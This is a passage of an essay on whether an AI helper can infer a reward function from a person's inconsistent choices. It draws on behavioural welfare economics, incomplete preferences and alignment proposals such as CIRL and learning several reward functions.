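Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker imagine a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. In their method, the doctor fits the answers to cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people choose between gambles in practice. The model assumes that people replace each probability p with a decision weight w(p), and that losses affect them more than equal gains do. The doctor then replaces the estimated weights with the true probabilities, removes the extra weight on losses, and picks the treatment that ranks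 highest in the corrected model.

A robot that infers rewards through an error model follows nearly the same steps. It attributes the distorted weights to the planner and treats what remains after the correction as R. Simulations like those of Chan and colleagues had a true R to recover because the experimenters specified it. Infante and colleagues doubt that real people have anything similar.

These disputes go back to the Allais paradox. Prospect theory can explain the usual choices if the step from 99% to 100% feels much bigger than the step from 10% to 11%, that is, if w(1.00) − w(0.99) is sufficiently larger than w(0.11) − w(0.10). The doctor's method treats this as an error about probabilities, but the people in these experiments know the probabilities because the experimenter has just told them. Nobody has shown that they were trying to maximise expected reward, even though their choices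 look as if they were doing so with false beliefs.

The doctor's method therefore relies on a picture in which an *inner rational agent*, with complete and consistent preferences, sits inside a psychological shell that distorts what it knows and does. Infante and colleagues object that economists proceed as if this picture were true and don't explain how the inner agent reasons. They don't accuse anyone of believing the picture literally. Psychologists can explain why Joe takes the cake at the front by how its position affects his attention, and labeling one distribution of attention correct adds nothing to the explanation.

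Some economists might identify the inner agent with system 2, the reflective side that Kleinberg and colleagues trusted in their model of social media users. Infante and colleagues reply that system 2 probably evolved to support older, quicker processes, and that there is no obvious reason to expect it to work out a complete set of preferences by itself. They accept that a two-system model may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try to quit and fail, so the smoker is one of the better cases for it.

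Infante and colleagues argue that there is no general reason to expect any of the many reward functions compatible with a person's behavior to be the right one. This objection goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which still allows one of them to be right. If Infante and colleagues are correct, adding normative assumptions would still give the robot a definite answer, but the assumptions would have created that answer.

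### Replies to the critique

Hausman replied that we can attribute a preference to Joe without assuming an inner agent, as long as we know what he cares about, how he feels afterwards, and whether he agrees with our account of him. People ordinarily judge their friends in much the same way, and the approach seems fairly convincing for a smoker who has tried to quit five times. It is less convincing for Joe, whose feelings seem to depend on whether he is standing by the counter or the mirror.

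*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how well a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. If purified preferences only have to be structurally rational, an economist can describe them without supposing that some part of the person produces them by faultless reasoning, so the psychological objection no longer applies. A helper would still have to choose how to make the smoker's attitudes fit together, since dropping either the wish to quit or the wish to smoke would do so.

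Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, offers another reply. She accepts that Sugden has a powerful case against hidden preferences and inner rational agents, but argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework can withstand it if given different normative foundations, so there is less need for Sugden's more radical alternative. Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, also answers Sugden and sets out limitations of his alternative.

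Sugden's alternative is to judge policies by the opportunities they give people, without asking which preferences lie behind their choices. People who know that their choices depend on circumstances may still want others to respect those choices. A helper that followed this idea would make it easy for the man both to buy cigarettes and to get help with quitting. It would never have to decide which of his choices were mistakes, but it would be no use to him at four in the afternoon if he wanted help resisting a cigarette.

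### When there is no single ranking

SuperReasoner couldn't rank cake against fruit. Philosophers and economists call such preferences *incomplete*, which is different from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs would take whichever one paid an extra $10 a year, but someone who can't compare a career in music with one in law probably still couldn't if one of the salaries rose slightly.

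Many economists assume that rational preferences are complete. One possible justification is that other people can exploit anyone whose choices don't fit a ranking, using a series of trades that leaves her with less than she started with. Infante and colleagues point out that a person who refuses every trade can't be exploited this way, even though no fixed ranking of goods explains why she always prefers whatever she has.

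*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, the 2025 paper on shutdown commands, models a person with incomplete preferences who has to choose anyway. She judges options by two reward functions and has no fixed rate of exchange between them. To choose, she weighs one against the other with a weight w that varies a little from one choice to the next.

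Suppose a cigarette gives the smoker 4 in pleasure and 0 in health, and going without gives him 0 in pleasure and 4 in health. He puts a weight of w on pleasure and 1 − w on health, so he smokes whenever w is above 0.5. If w follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.1, he smokes on about 31% of occasions. A robot that models him with a single reward function would infer that he slightly prefers not to smoke and often makes mistakes. By his own judgment he has made none, because each time he chose what he then thought best.

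Other choices would distinguish this man from a careless, or noisily rational, one. When one option is better for both pleasure and health, he always takes it, whereas the careless man sometimes takes the worse one by accident. A robot that observed such choices could learn that his apparent errors occur only where his values conflict.

The mistake also affects whether the robot defers. As in the off-switch game, a robot has less reason to consult a person who seems unreliable, and the paper proves that consulting her is never the best choice for a robot with no uncertainty about her. It proposes letting people say that they can't compare two options, which most data for training chat assistants don't allow, and having the robot learn several reward functions instead of one. When neither option is better under every reward function, the robot stays undecided and doesn't act. That is reasonable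 for a robot that can wait, but a helper standing by the bed at six can't put off deciding whether to knock.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, draws a broader conclusion from Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality, mercy and loyalty are often *incommensurable*, meaning that they share no common scale. If that is true, there are no right weights to find for these values, and no consistent reward function can represent everything people value, because a reward function gives every outcome a number and therefore ranks every pair.

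Spizzirri argues that learning several reward functions only postpones the problem. A robot can list the options that no other option beats on every count, but it must eventually act on one. To choose, it has to apply some weighting, pick arbitrarily or ask a person, and he argues that asking about every decision would be impractical on a large scale.

His argument depends on Berlin's view, which he doesn't try to prove, and it counts most against a machine that must settle conflicts between values for many people. An assistant that works for one man can ask him about the few conflicts that come up often. Asking is useful even if he has no settled ranking, because it leaves the decision with him. In that case his answer doesn't reveal an existing preference, so the robot shouldn't treat it as strong evidence of what he would say next time.

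Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), rejecting the assumption that AI systems should maximise human preferences. They propose that these systems instead follow standards suited to their social role and negotiated by the people affected. We expect a good doctor or secretary to know when to remind someone of a resolution and when to leave him alone, without working out his reward function. Someone would still have to write those standards, and people who disagree about whether the smoker is making a mistake may also disagree about what a good assistant should do for him.

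### A reward function as a useful approximation

One can accept much of this criticism and still use reward functions. Bleichrodt and colleagues concede that whether true underlying preferences exist is controversial, but they defend their method as the best available when a doctor has to decide using "quick and dirty data".

Infante and colleagues do not object to a doctor building a consistent model of a patient's preferences, as long as the doctor doesn't claim that the patient had those preferences all along. They call this *regularisation*, which here means tidying up data to fit a model. For example, an economist who maps unemployment may need to give every job seeker one home address, although some have two and some have none. She will assign these cases more or less arbitrarily, and the map can still be useful, but she shouldn't claim to have discovered where those people really live.

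The approximation does more harm when the person is more inconsistent. Bernheim and Rangel prove that when departures from standard rationality are small, an economist can ignore them and still get approximately the right answer about what is good for someone. This supports using reward functions for drivers' routes, where people's choices are fairly consistent. It offers less support in the smoker's case, because his morning and afternoon choices are opposites.

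Even then, only some decisions depend on the arbitrary part. Suppose one student values the mug at $3.12 or $7.12 depending on how someone asks her. A helper can safely sell it for $10 or turn down an offer of $2, since both valuations support those decisions. If the offer is $5, the helper's choice depends on which valuation its designer put in the model. Under almost any plausible reward function for the smoker, a helper should not offer him cigarettes he hasn't asked for. But whether it should hide the packet he bought this morning depends on how the designer resolved the conflict between the smoker's wishes.

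A designer who has only regularised the data can't claim that the robot is correcting the man's mistake when it hides the packet. Infante and colleagues make the same point about economists, who would have to stop saying that their policies help people avoid errors. A CIRL robot could still be useful, but its designer would be responsible for a choice that the theory treats as an inference about the man.
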